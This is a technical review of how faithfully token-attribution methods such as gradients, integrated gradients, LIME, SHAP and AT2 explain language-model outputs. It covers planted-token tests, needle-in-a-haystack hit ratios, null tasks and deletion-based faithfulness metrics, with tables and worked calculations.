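In 2021, Bastings and colleagues published a protocol for planting tokens, which they revised in 2022. They used three English datasets, each with two labels: the short SST2 sentences, IMDB film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They added new tokens to the model's vocabulary, such as "#0" and "#1". These tokens never occur in the original data, so the model can learn their meaning only from the planted examples.

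To make a planted example, the researchers took a text from the dataset, inserted the new tokens at random positions and replaced the label with one determined by those tokens. Under the simplest rule, "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1. Under the token-in-context rule, "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if another special token also appears in the text. Under the ordered-pair rule, the text contains both "#0" and "#1", and whichever comes first determines the label. For the last two rules, they also inserted single special tokens into ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that a lone token would not predict the label.

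The planted examples made each training set 20% larger. Models trained on the mixture scored at least 99.7% on test sets of only planted examples, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. The labels in these test sets depend only on the planted tokens, so the models trained on the mixture must have used them. Their accuracy on the ordinary test data fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

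Two measures then compare each method's ranking with the planted tokens. Precision at $k$ is the share of the $k$ planted tokens that have one of the $k$ highest scores, where $k$ is 1 for the simplest rule and 2 for the others. Mean rank is how far down the ranking one must read, on average, to find all the planted tokens. The table gives precision for BERT, except that the figure for random order comes from the tests on LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time. LIME used 3,000 partly masked versions of each text.

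| Method | SST2, single | SST2, in context | SST2, ordered | IMDB, single | IMDB, in context | IMDB, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Mean of the gradient | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
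| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Random order | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The gradient norm was close to perfect on BERT and did equally well on the Wikipedia comments. The best baseline for integrated gradients depends on both the dataset and the rule. The padding baseline beat the mask baseline on single tokens in SST2 but did far worse on the IMDB reviews. Taking 1,000 steps along the path instead of 100 hardly helped.

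On the LSTMs, the ranking of the methods was almost reversed. Gradient times input found the single planted token every time on all three datasets. The gradient norm found it in 95% of SST2 sentences and all the IMDB reviews, but in only 37% of the Wikipedia comments. Under the two-token rules, its precision was about one half on every dataset. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

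### Right token, wrong sign

On BERT, gradient times input seems to have often given the planted token a large score with the wrong sign. On SST2, it ranked the single planted token first in 29% of sentences, about five times as often as a random order would. Yet the token's mean rank was 17, worse than the 11 expected from a random order, so its mean rank in the other 71% of sentences must have been about 23. That is near the very bottom, because a random mean rank of 11 implies sentences of about 21 tokens, and BERT's tokenizer, which splits rare words, probably produces a few more.

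Results on the other datasets were similar. When gradient times input missed the single planted token, it ranked that token about 257th on average in IMDB reviews of roughly 240 tokens, and about 55th in Wikipedia comments of roughly 53.

In a signed ranking, the tokens at the bottom are those the method scores as the strongest evidence against the predicted label. A display that uses one colour for support and another for opposition would therefore still have marked the planted token strongly, but often in the wrong colour. The disagreement over "eastwood" fits this pattern. Sorting by absolute value would probably have found the planted token much more often. Checking both ends of the list would help a developer who is looking for a suspicious token.

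BERT's architecture may explain these results. Its first step adds position information to each embedding and rescales the result to a standard size. If the position information has little influence, stretching or shrinking an embedding has almost no effect. Gradient times input measures this effect, so its scores would be small and their signs unreliable. The gradient norm also measures the effect of changes in all other directions, where the model is sensitive to the token. This would also explain why integrated gradients with a zero baseline matches gradient times input to two decimals in every column. The straight path to zero only shrinks the embeddings, so the gradient points in nearly the same direction at every step. Bastings and colleagues reported the match but did not test this explanation.

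### Did the model need both tokens?

The ground truth is less certain for the two-token rules than for the single-token rule. Every example in the synthetic test set for the token-in-context rule contains the context token, so a model that used only "#0" or "#1" would still have scored 100%. Using the context would have helped the model on the ordinary training examples with a lone token, but the accuracy figures don't show whether it learned to do so. If the LSTM relied mainly on one of the two tokens, a precision of one half could be the right result for the gradient norm.

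There is some evidence against this reading. On the Wikipedia comments, integrated gradients with a zero baseline reached a precision of 0.95 for the same LSTM and rule, compared with 0.07 for a random order. It is unlikely to have ranked the context token at the top so consistently if the model had ignored that token. Removing the context token, or swapping "#0" for "#1", would directly measure how much each token matters in each sentence.

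Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) use a similar intervention to test attribution methods on image classifiers in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. They train a classifier to respond to a trigger pattern and stamp that pattern on an image. They then replace the pixels that an attribution method highlights with the corresponding pixels from the clean image. The same replacement would work for text, because every planted example has an original without the special tokens.

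Yang and colleagues also propose four criteria for such benchmarks. The test should leave the model unchanged and use only inputs like those the model was trained on. The correct attribution should be verifiable, and the measure should respond when the scores change. The protocol for planted tokens does well on the first two criteria, since the model has seen such tokens in training and the test deletes nothing. But the researchers altered the model under test to depend on an unusually clear signal, so a method that finds "#0" may still miss an ordinary word with a weaker effect.

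### A secret sentence in a long prompt

Planting the answer in the prompt avoids retraining the model. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted the needle-in-a-haystack test, a common test of long-context retrieval. Their prompt starts with general instructions, continues with a long passage of unrelated text that has the sentence 'The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is "Yin"' inserted somewhere in it, and ends by asking for the password. The researchers check that the model answers correctly, then apply each attribution method to the output token "Yin".

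They scale each method's scores to sum to one and measure the hit ratio, which they define as

$$\text{hit ratio} = \frac{\text{score of the instructions, the secret sentence and the question}}{\text{score of the whole prompt}}$$

All other text counts as filler, so any score it gets is a mistake by this definition. The results are averages over several positions of the secret sentence, from 10% to 90% of the way through the passage.

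The comparison includes the gradient norm, gradient times input and four methods designed for language models. TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of token subsets. TDD tracks how the distribution over output tokens shifts as the model reads the prompt. AtMan suppresses the attention to a token and records the effect. AT2, from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), learns from ablations how much each head's attention weights should count.

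The table gives the hit ratios for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a 2023 model. In the uniform row, every token gets the same score. The last three columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Method | Hit ratio, 1K tokens | Hit ratio, 4K tokens | Multiple of uniform, 1K | Multiple of uniform, 4K | Expected at 4K from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 7.50% | 1.88% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.9% |
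| Gradient norm | 11.49% | 2.28% | 1.5 | 1.2 | 3.0% |
| Gradient times input | 12.20% | 1.68% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 3.2% |
| TDD | 15.57% | 3.37% | 2.1 | 1.8 | 4.2% |
| TokenSHAP | 17.73% | 5.24% | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4.8% |
| AtMan | 19.94% | 4.34% | 2.7 | 2.3 | 5.5% |
| AT2 | 21.15% | 6.62% | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.9% |

Zhang and colleagues call the fall a steep collapse in accuracy. Their own method, attention bias optimization, reached higher hit ratios than all of these.

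### How much of the fall is dilution?

A longer passage lowers the hit ratio even if a method separates relevant tokens from filler equally well at both lengths. For example, the uniform score, which uses no information about the prompt, falls from 7.50% to 1.88%. The multiples in the table are each method's score divided by the uniform score. Gradient times input drops from 1.6 to 0.9 times the uniform score, while AT2 rises from 2.8 to 3.5 times.

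The multiples have a drawback, because their highest possible value also grows with the length of the prompt. A better comparison uses the average score of a relevant token, $r$, and the average score of a filler token, $b$. With $k$ relevant tokens in a prompt of $n$ tokens, the hit ratio is

$$H = \frac{k\,r}{k\,r + (n - k)\,b}$$

The uniform score at 1K implies $k = 75$. AT2's hit ratio of 21.15% then means that a relevant token scores on average 3.3 times as much as a filler token. If this factor stayed the same, the hit ratio at 4K would be

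$$H = \frac{75 \times 3.3}{75 \times 3.3 + 3925} \approx 5.9\%$$

AT2's measured value is 6.62%, so dilution accounts for all of its fall, and AT2 separates the tokens slightly better in the longer prompt. For gradient times input, dilution accounts for a fall from 12.2% to 3.2%. The further fall to 1.68% means that the method separates the tokens less well in the longer prompt, where it does slightly worse than a uniform score.

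Zhang and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1, using prompts of up to 10K tokens. All six methods separated relevant tokens from filler better at 10K than at 1K on both models. On Mistral, for example, AT2 rose from 2.8 to 7.8 times the uniform score. The decline at 4K on Llama 2 may be related to that model's limit of 4,096 tokens, since TDD and AtMan also had higher multiples at 2K and 3K than at 1K.

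Zhang and colleagues stress that existing methods put over 90% of the score on irrelevant tokens in 10K prompts. That figure needs the same correction, because a uniform score would put over 99% on irrelevant tokens in those prompts, and 92.5% even in the 1K prompt on Llama 2.

Dilution still matters to anyone who reads the scores as shares of the explanation. At 4K tokens, AT2 separates the tokens reasonably well but assigns 93% of its total score to filler. Dilution matters less to someone who reads only the highest scores, because thousands of tiny scores can add up to a large share without any of them ranking near the top.

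A second test by Zhang and colleagues supports this distinction. They deleted the lowest-scoring 90% of tokens from long question-answering prompts and measured how often Qwen3-14B still answered correctly. Accuracy was 3.6% with uniform scores, 41.0% with the gradient norm, 41.2% with gradient times input and 56.0% with AT2. The two gradient methods' rankings are therefore informative, although their hit ratios in the haystack test were close to those of uniform scores. Some of the advantage over uniform scores could come from keeping the question intact, if the question's tokens could be deleted. The models also differ from those in the haystack test.

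### What counts as a hit

In Llama 2's tokenization, the secret sentence makes up only 17 of the 75 tokens that count toward the hit ratio. The closing question has 19, and the instructions have about 39. A method that put a fifth of its total on "You are a helpful AI chat bot" would get about the same hit ratio as AT2 at 1K, and so would one that put a fifth on "Yin". Rollout's preference for early tokens would raise its hit ratio. A tendency to highlight the last words before the answer, which Yin and Neubig observed when the target has no foil, would also raise a method's hit ratio.

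The hit ratio counts every word in the secret sentence equally. "Zone" counts as much as "Yin", although replacing "Yin" with another name would almost certainly change the answer and replacing "zone" with "area" probably wouldn't. Shifting the whole score from one word to the other wouldn't change the hit ratio, so it doesn't meet the fourth criterion of Yang and colleagues. It also doesn't distinguish a score just outside the secret sentence from one 3,000 tokens away.

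Zhang and colleagues report that the scores existing methods misplace tend to go to frequent function words, such as "the", "is" and "of", and to the boundaries between sentences and paragraphs. They conclude that the methods do not distinguish tokens that are prominent in the attention pattern from tokens that influence the answer.

That is plausible, but their evidence is a heat map of AT2 on a 1K prompt, and they give no counts by type of token. Function words and punctuation are also among the most common tokens in English prose, so randomly scattered scores would often land on them too. It would help to compare the average scores of function words and content words, and to separate the filler before the secret sentence from the filler after it, since only the filler after it can hold a copy of the secret.

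### Does the filler really have no effect?

The hit ratio also assumes that the filler has no influence on the answer, which Zhang and colleagues take to follow from how the prompt is constructed. Any single filler word is surely unimportant, but together the filler words compete with the secret for attention.

A single attention head shows how this affects the ideal score. Suppose that the head copies the password from one token with an attention logit of 8, while each filler token has a logit of 0 and a value of 0. With 925 filler tokens, the password gets a weight $s$ of 0.763, and with 3,925 it gets only 0.432. Deleting the password lowers the output by $s$. Deleting a filler token with weight $w$ raises the output by about $s\,w$, because the password takes over most of the freed attention. The filler weights sum to $1 - s$, so the absolute effects of all the single deletions in the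 filler add up to about $s(1 - s)$. If the hit ratio uses absolute values, deletion scores would therefore reach

$$H = \frac{s}{s + s(1 - s)} = \frac{1}{2 - s}$$

This is 81% for the shorter prompt and 64% for the longer one, so even scores that exactly match the effect of every deletion would fall short of 100%, and further short as the prompt gets longer. The effect could be larger or smaller in a real model, but it can be measured. Jin and colleagues, for example, also replaced filler words in their retrieval prompts and recorded how the output changed.

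The example also shows that the treatment of signs matters. The filler tokens have negative scores here because each slightly weakens the answer. If the scores kept their signs and were scaled to sum to one, the password's share would be 131% in the shorter prompt. This choice affects the hit ratio of gradient times input but not that of the gradient norm, which is never negative.

### How far from the cause do the scores fall?

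No published study appears to report how many tokens separate the highest-scoring token from a planted cause. Several report related measurements. Arora and colleagues, for instance, give distances in tokens for the neurons that contribute most to an output, but they count from the output position, not from a known cause.

In its needle tests on Qwen3-8B, *DeltaTrace* measures recall, the share of the planted text that falls in the highest-scoring 10% of tokens. Its recall was 6 to 24 percentage points higher than FlashTrace's, an earlier method for long responses. Recall depends only on the ranking, so thousands of tiny scores on filler tokens can't lower it. But 10% of a 4,000-token prompt is 400 tokens, enough to include a short planted sentence and much of the text around it.

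The method that found more of the planted sentences didn't always do better in a deletion test, in which the researchers deleted the highest-scoring tokens and tracked the probability of the response. Three of the six needle tasks ask for the values of two, four or eight different keys. In all three, DeltaTrace recovered more of the planted sentences than FlashTrace, but FlashTrace did better in the deletion test. This may be because the planted sentences contain both words that matter and words that don't, and finding either raises a method's recall.

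*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests diffusion language models, which produce a text by refining all of it over several steps, on reasoning problems where a known chain of facts leads to the answer. On problems that the model solved, the attribution scores favoured facts on the correct chain over randomly chosen links. This is a stricter comparison than a uniform score, because the random links are facts of the same form. However, the scores picked out the correct chain almost as well when the model gave the wrong answer. The model may have used the right facts and made a mistake later, or the method may mark facts that match the question whether or not the model uses them. Replacing those facts and checking whether the answer changes would help to distinguish these explanations.

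Bastings and colleagues published their datasets and models, so researchers could use them to measure directly how far the highlighted token is from the planted one. The IMDB reviews are better for this because a random highlight would fall within two tokens of the planted one only 2% of the time in a 240-token review, compared with 22% in a 21-token sentence.

However, tokens planted at random positions have no natural connection to the words around them, so they can't be used to test whether a method tends to pick framing words like "password is", but the haystack prompt can. Replacing "Yin" with another name would confirm that the name is the cause, and the distance would then be measured from that one token instead of from the 75 that now count as hits.

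## How can displacement be detected when the cause is unknown?

The texts that people most want explained have no planted cause to check an attribution against. Researchers can still run an attribution method on a task where no token should matter more than another, and see whether it scores certain positions or words higher. For a real text, they can delete or replace the highlighted tokens and check whether the output changes more than when they do the same to other tokens.

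### A task with nothing to learn

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, built three such null tasks. Every text had 20 tokens and a random label. One task used random sequences of "the", "table" and full stops. Another used only full stops and commas, and the third used a set of different punctuation marks, each appearing once, in random order. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 successor, on 8,000 texts per task, using ten random seeds. As expected, the models performed at chance level.

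For 1,000 test texts per run, they recorded which token each attribution method ranked first. Nothing in the task favours any position, so the top-ranked tokens should spread evenly over all 20. The researchers compared distributions with the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2 \frac{Q_i}{M_i}}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

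Let $P_a$ be the distribution for method $a$ over all ten seeds, $P_a^{(s)}$ the one for seed $s$ alone, and $U$ the even distribution. The three measures of bias are

$$\text{Bias-agg} = \mathrm{JS}(P_a, U), \qquad \text{Bias-cons} = \operatorname*{mean}_{s < t}\, \mathrm{JS}(P_a^{(s)}, P_a^{(t)}), \qquad \text{Bias-attr} = \operatorname*{mean}_{a' \ne a}\, \mathrm{JS}(P_a, P_{a'})$$

Bias-agg measures how strong a method's preference for certain token positions is, Bias-cons measures how much that preference changes with the random seed, and Bias-attr measures how far the method differs from the other methods on the same models. The same formulas can also be applied to kinds of token.

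Bias-agg would be 0.65 if 75% of the top-ranked tokens were at one position and the rest were spread evenly. With 10,000 texts, chance alone would produce about 0.02. The table gives Bias-agg for positions, and its last row gives the averages for kinds of token. "Plain gradient" means the gradient without multiplication by the embedding, and Partition SHAP estimates Shapley values for groups of tokens. The formula given earlier is for integrated gradients with the multiplication.

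| Method | Words, BERT | Words, ModernBERT | Stops and commas, BERT | Stops and commas, ModernBERT | Unique marks, BERT | Unique marks, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Plain gradient | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
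| Integrated gradients, not multiplied | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients, multiplied | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Average for positions | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Average for kinds of token | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The plain gradient had the strongest position preference in five of the six columns. In ModernBERT, its top-ranked tokens in the sequences of stops and commas were concentrated at the first position. ModernBERT had the weaker position preference in 13 of 18 comparisons, and BERT had the weaker preference for particular kinds of token in 15 of 18. Kamp and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, but it is between the two models and does not hold across methods. On BERT with unique marks, for example, the plain gradient had the strongest preference for both position and kind of token.

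A preference on a null task does not prove that the method is wrong. Random labels give a model no reason to rely on the first position, but training may still leave it more sensitive to that position, and a faithful method would then highlight it. Bias-cons was well above what random choices would produce, so the preferences differ between seeds, which suggests that the trained model contributes to them. But methods gave very different results on the same networks, such as 0.16 and 0.66 in the fourth column, so at least part of the preference must come from the method or from what it measures.

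Replacing the token at each position and comparing the effects would separate these explanations. The researchers did run deletion tests on the unique marks. Removing the top-ranked token hardly changed the predictions, and neither did removing everything else, so the methods were ranking very small effects. A slight preference can decide such a ranking but have no influence in a text with a strong cause.

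In every column, the method with the highest Bias-attr for positions also had the highest Bias-agg. Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that an explanation unlike all the others is more likely to be unreliable. The pattern is partly arithmetic, because if most methods are close to the even distribution, the one farthest from them will also be far from even. It is still a reason to double-check a highlight that only one method produces.

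### Shuffled causal sentences

The follow-up used real sentences about subjects such as climate and traffic. Each text contained three sentences that stated a causal relation, or three that did not, and every set appeared in all six orders. Both models learned to distinguish the two types of text almost perfectly. If the same sentence dominates the decision in all six orders, the top-ranked token should fall in the first, middle and last sentence equally often.

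For BERT, it fell slightly more often in the last sentence, especially in texts without causal relations. ModernBERT was closer to even, with a Bias-agg of 0.01 to 0.03 on texts without causal relations and from 0.01 for LIME to 0.11 for Partition SHAP on texts with them. These distances are much smaller than most of those on the null tasks, although three sentences leave less room for a preference than 20 positions. Shuffling the sentences does not rule out that BERT itself gives more weight to the last one.

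LIME on BERT mostly picked causal verbs such as "produce" and "influence", while integrated gradients on ModernBERT picked causal verbs along with punctuation, determiners and topic words such as "climate".

### Do methods agree on the phrase?

A determiner may rank first because it is next to an important noun. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) examined this in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, using DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They divided the text into short phrases and counted a phrase as selected if it contained at least one token the method selected. Their agreement measure is 0.5 when two methods never select the same item and 1 when they always do.

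The same six methods had an average agreement of 0.61 on tokens and 0.69 on phrases, compared with 0.54 and 0.57 for random selection. In 1,963 two-word phrases that several methods had selected, such as "the ships", the plain gradient chose the noun 99% of the time. In almost half of those cases, gradient times input chose the determiner, so the two methods agreed on the phrase but not on the word.

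Much of the average gain from phrases seems to come from phrases being larger targets. The random baselines assume four selected tokens per text, but the rule used to get 0.61 and 0.69 selected between 4.5 and 7.3, depending on the method. When Kamp and colleagues shuffled each method's own scores and applied the same rule, chance agreement averaged 0.58 on tokens and 0.66 on phrases, about 0.03 below the actual agreement in both cases. With a stricter rule that ignored negative scores, every method agreed better with the other methods than with its shuffled scores.

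Gradient times input and both versions of integrated gradients put about 10% of their top four selections on punctuation. The full stops in these texts carry almost no information about the label, so the researchers suspect that some methods find the approximate location of a signal but not the exact token, which would be displacement by a short distance. The later null tasks suggest another possible reason: a method may favour some kinds of token.

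Scoring phrases would hide the difference between "the" and "ships", which is useful if the reader only wants to know which part of the sentence mattered. But it can also hide a difference that matters, such as when the model responds to "no" in "no evidence". It would not fix the password example, because "is" and "Yin" belong to different phrases. Adding up the token scores would also favour longer phrases, just as it favours words split into many tokens. Kamp and colleagues doubt that such a sum makes sense if a method systematically favours one word class within a phrase. Even perfect agreement between methods would not show that the phrase caused the output, because methods can share an error.

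### What deletion tests measure

Deletion tests change the input and so come closer to the question of cause. The two most common measures come from a benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues, *ERASER* (2019). Let $r$ be the highlighted tokens, $x \setminus r$ the text without them, and $p(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives to the output $y$. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid r)$$

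Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability after deleting the highlighted text, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the drop after deleting everything else. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) explains that a low value is good here, although the name suggests the opposite.

In the earlier two-token model, comprehensiveness barely separates the name from its neighbour, because the output depends on both. Sufficiency separates them no better. When computed with the target in place of the probability, sufficiency is 0.482 for the name and 0.500 for the neighbour.

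Part of the drop may also come from the broken text, as with any deletion. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue for testing with texts that resemble the training data.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted an altered text as out of distribution if the model assigned it a lower likelihood than it assigned to 99% of the original SST2 sentences. The table gives the range over three attribution methods for instruction-tuned and task-fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2B, a small Google model. In the last row, a separate language model, called an editor, filled the gaps with fluent text.

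| Treatment of the highlighted tokens | Instruction-tuned | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 20–81% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Replaced with an "unknown word" token | 97–100% | 0.6–1.8% |
| Replaced with a mask token | 93–99% | 0–0.5% |
| Hidden from attention | 63–81% | 0–0.1% |
| Rewritten by an editor | 1–11% | 0.4–2.0% |

The fine-tuned model's low rates do not necessarily mean that it handles gaps well. Fine-tuning can erase what a model learned about general properties of language, and its probabilities may then no longer reflect that a text is broken.

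A model's developer can even exploit the unusual inputs. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that detects when a text has been cut down and changes the prediction only then. On one dataset, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention scores from 0.13 to 0.61 and that of random scores from 0.05 to 0.65, without changing the model's accuracy on whole texts.

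### Comparison with random tokens

A comprehensiveness of 0.3 means little if deleting any other fifth of the text would have the same effect. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, therefore compare each highlight with random sets of tokens. They keep the highest-scoring 20% of tokens, alter the rest, and compute how much of the prediction remains:

$$\mathrm{NSR}(r) = \frac{s(x_r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

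Here $s$ is the model's score for its answer, $x_r$ is the text with only the tokens in $r$ kept, and $\emptyset$ is an empty input. In their example, a model scores "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" at 0.78 for positive, and at 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain. The score for an empty input is 0.50, so the two words preserve $0.22 / 0.28 = 79\%$ of the prediction. The researchers repeat this with 50 random sets of the same size, and the win rate is the share of those sets that preserve less.

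Suppose that only one token matters and that small random differences decide between sets that are otherwise equal. A random fifth of the tokens contains the cause 20% of the time. A method that always includes the cause beats the 80% of random sets that lack it and half of the 20% that contain it, for a win rate of 90%. A method that highlights only the cause's neighbours beats half of the 80% that lack the cause and none of the others, for a win rate of 40%. Consistent displacement would therefore produce a win rate only slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

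Basu and Chakraborty tested attention and gradient scores on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and on four English datasets. With deletion as the intervention, 18 of the 56 win rates were below 50%, 14 of the 28 for gradients and 4 of the 28 for attention. Nine of the 18 were between 45% and 50% and could be due to chance, since the published confidence intervals for other results extend up to about 5 points on either side. Eight of the nine lower win rates were for gradients.

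In four short reviews, the gradient highlighted words such as "a" instead of "gorgeous" or "funny", and its win rate was 0%. The researchers report that gradient scores often favoured function words at the start of a sentence. The preference for the first position seen on the null tasks would produce the same pattern, although the models in those tasks were of a different type.

Their other intervention, retrieval infill, fills the gaps with words from other texts in the dataset, after excluding words that indicate the label. On e-SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention's win rate on Llama 3.2 fell from 86.4% with deletion to 42.6% with infill. The gradient's win rate stayed at about 83%, so attention went from slightly ahead of the gradient to far behind it. On the long IMDB reviews, attention's win rate on the same model rose from 71.3% with deletion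 to 91.8% with infill.

Infill has its own weakness, because the words it takes from other reviews can carry an opinion even if they do not state the label. Basu and Chakraborty recommend using several interventions and trusting the result more when the interventions agree. For attention on Qwen 2.5 with e-SNLI, the win rates under the two interventions were 77.3% and 77.5%. This agreement is useful evidence, but both interventions keep the same highlighted tokens and destroy the context around them. A highlight that covers both the cause and its neighbour could therefore do well under both without showing which token mattered.

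The number of random sets also limits what the test can show about a single text. If $b$ of $M$ random sets do at least as well as the highlight, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{M + 1}$$

With the 100 random sets used for BERT, the p-value can never fall below 0.0099. The researchers correct for testing many texts with the Benjamini-Hochberg method at a level of 10%. If they applied this across all 500 texts of a dataset, either at least 50 texts (10%) would count as significant or none would. The published shares of significant texts are consistent with this, since they are all either 0% or above 11%. A share of 0% therefore does not mean that every highlight was as poor as a random one.

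### Comparing equal amounts of text

ICE keeps the same number of tokens for every method. Other tests let the attribution scores decide how much text to keep, which can favour a method simply because its scores are larger. Soft-NS, a gentler version of the sufficiency test, keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score $s_i$ and otherwise sets it to zero. Soft-NC, the counterpart of comprehensiveness, keeps it with probability $1 - s_i$. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the original output distribution and the new one, and $\Delta_0$ the distance when all embeddings are zero. Then

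$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

Higher values are better for both Soft-NS and Soft-NC. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that the expected number of tokens kept under Soft-NS is the sum of the attribution scores. A method with larger average scores keeps more text under Soft-NS and removes more under Soft-NC, and either effect can improve its result.

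On IMDB reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores kept 80 words on average and reached a Soft-NS of 0.132, beating every established method in the comparison. Gradient times input kept 19 words and reached 0.086, and attention kept 17 and reached 0.052. Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA with a Soft-NC test, so differences in the average score may have contributed to HETA's large lead on that test.

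Huang and Chan's correction, called π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, raises all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a fixed $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose one method scores four tokens 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them the squares of those scores, 0.81, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.01. The rankings are the same, but the original test would keep an average of 1.4 tokens for the first method and 0.92 for the second. After the correction, the two methods have the same scores. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and use the area under the resulting curve.

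With this correction, random scores had the lowest average π-Soft-NS on both models tested, as they should. The results for π-Soft-NC are less convincing. On the short SST2 sentences, random scores beat all the established methods on both models. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average, 0.919 to 0.887 on one model and 0.520 to 0.517 on the other. The larger lead depends entirely on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where values reached 2.4. Without BoolQ, attention and two other methods score higher than Grad-ELLM. Soft-NC scores rise with any shift in the output, including one caused by confusing the model, and equal retention does not change that.

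Huang and Chan also ran the tests with the attention weights frozen at their values for the original text. This mostly removes a token's effect on attention and leaves the effect of its content. Comparing a token's results with and without freezing could help detect displacement. If removing the token changes the output only when attention is free to shift, the token probably frames the answer rather than supplying it.

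### Fluent replacements

To avoid broken text, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained three language models as editors, which fill gaps so that the text fits a given label. For each attribution method, they masked the highest-scoring 10% of tokens and asked an editor to fill the gaps to support the classifier's second choice. If the classifier did not change its answer, they masked 20%, and so on up to 50%. A method does well if replacing a small share of the tokens is enough to change the answer.

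The table gives the average share over the three editors, calculated from the published figures, so lower is better.

| Method | SST2, fine-tuned | SST2, instruction-tuned | IMDB, fine-tuned | IMDB, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (sum of absolute values) | 33.5% | 41.2% | 30.6% | 42.8% |
| Deletion | 35.2% | 41.1% | 33.3% | 43.2% |
| Gradient times input | 41.0% | 43.2% | 36.3% | 41.6% |
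| Integrated gradients | 45.1% | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.5% |
| KernelSHAP | 45.0% | 43.7% | 43.8% | 43.5% |
| Random | 45.0% | 44.6% | 43.2% | 45.8% |

On the fine-tuned model, the gradient norm and deletion were clearly better than random. Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from masked samples, were not. This was a weak version of integrated gradients, with a zero baseline and only five steps, far fewer than usual. On the instruction-tuned model, the differences almost disappeared, and no method consistently beat random selection on a third dataset, which covered news topics.

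All three editors gave similar rankings of the methods. For the fine-tuned model, deletion and mask tokens also gave rankings close to these. For the instruction-tuned model, their rankings differed from the editors' and from each other, so the choice of intervention matters most for models that have not been trained on the specific task. Gemma 2B dates from 2024, but Basu and Chakraborty's 2026 results show a similar dependence on the choice of intervention in models up to four times as large.

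The test can still reward a method for highlighting a word next to the one that caused the output. If a method highlights "a" in "a good film", the editor may replace it with "no", which reverses the prediction without changing "good". The method then gets full marks, but the edit shows only that a new word in that position can change the prediction, not that the original word produced it.

### Checking a single highlight

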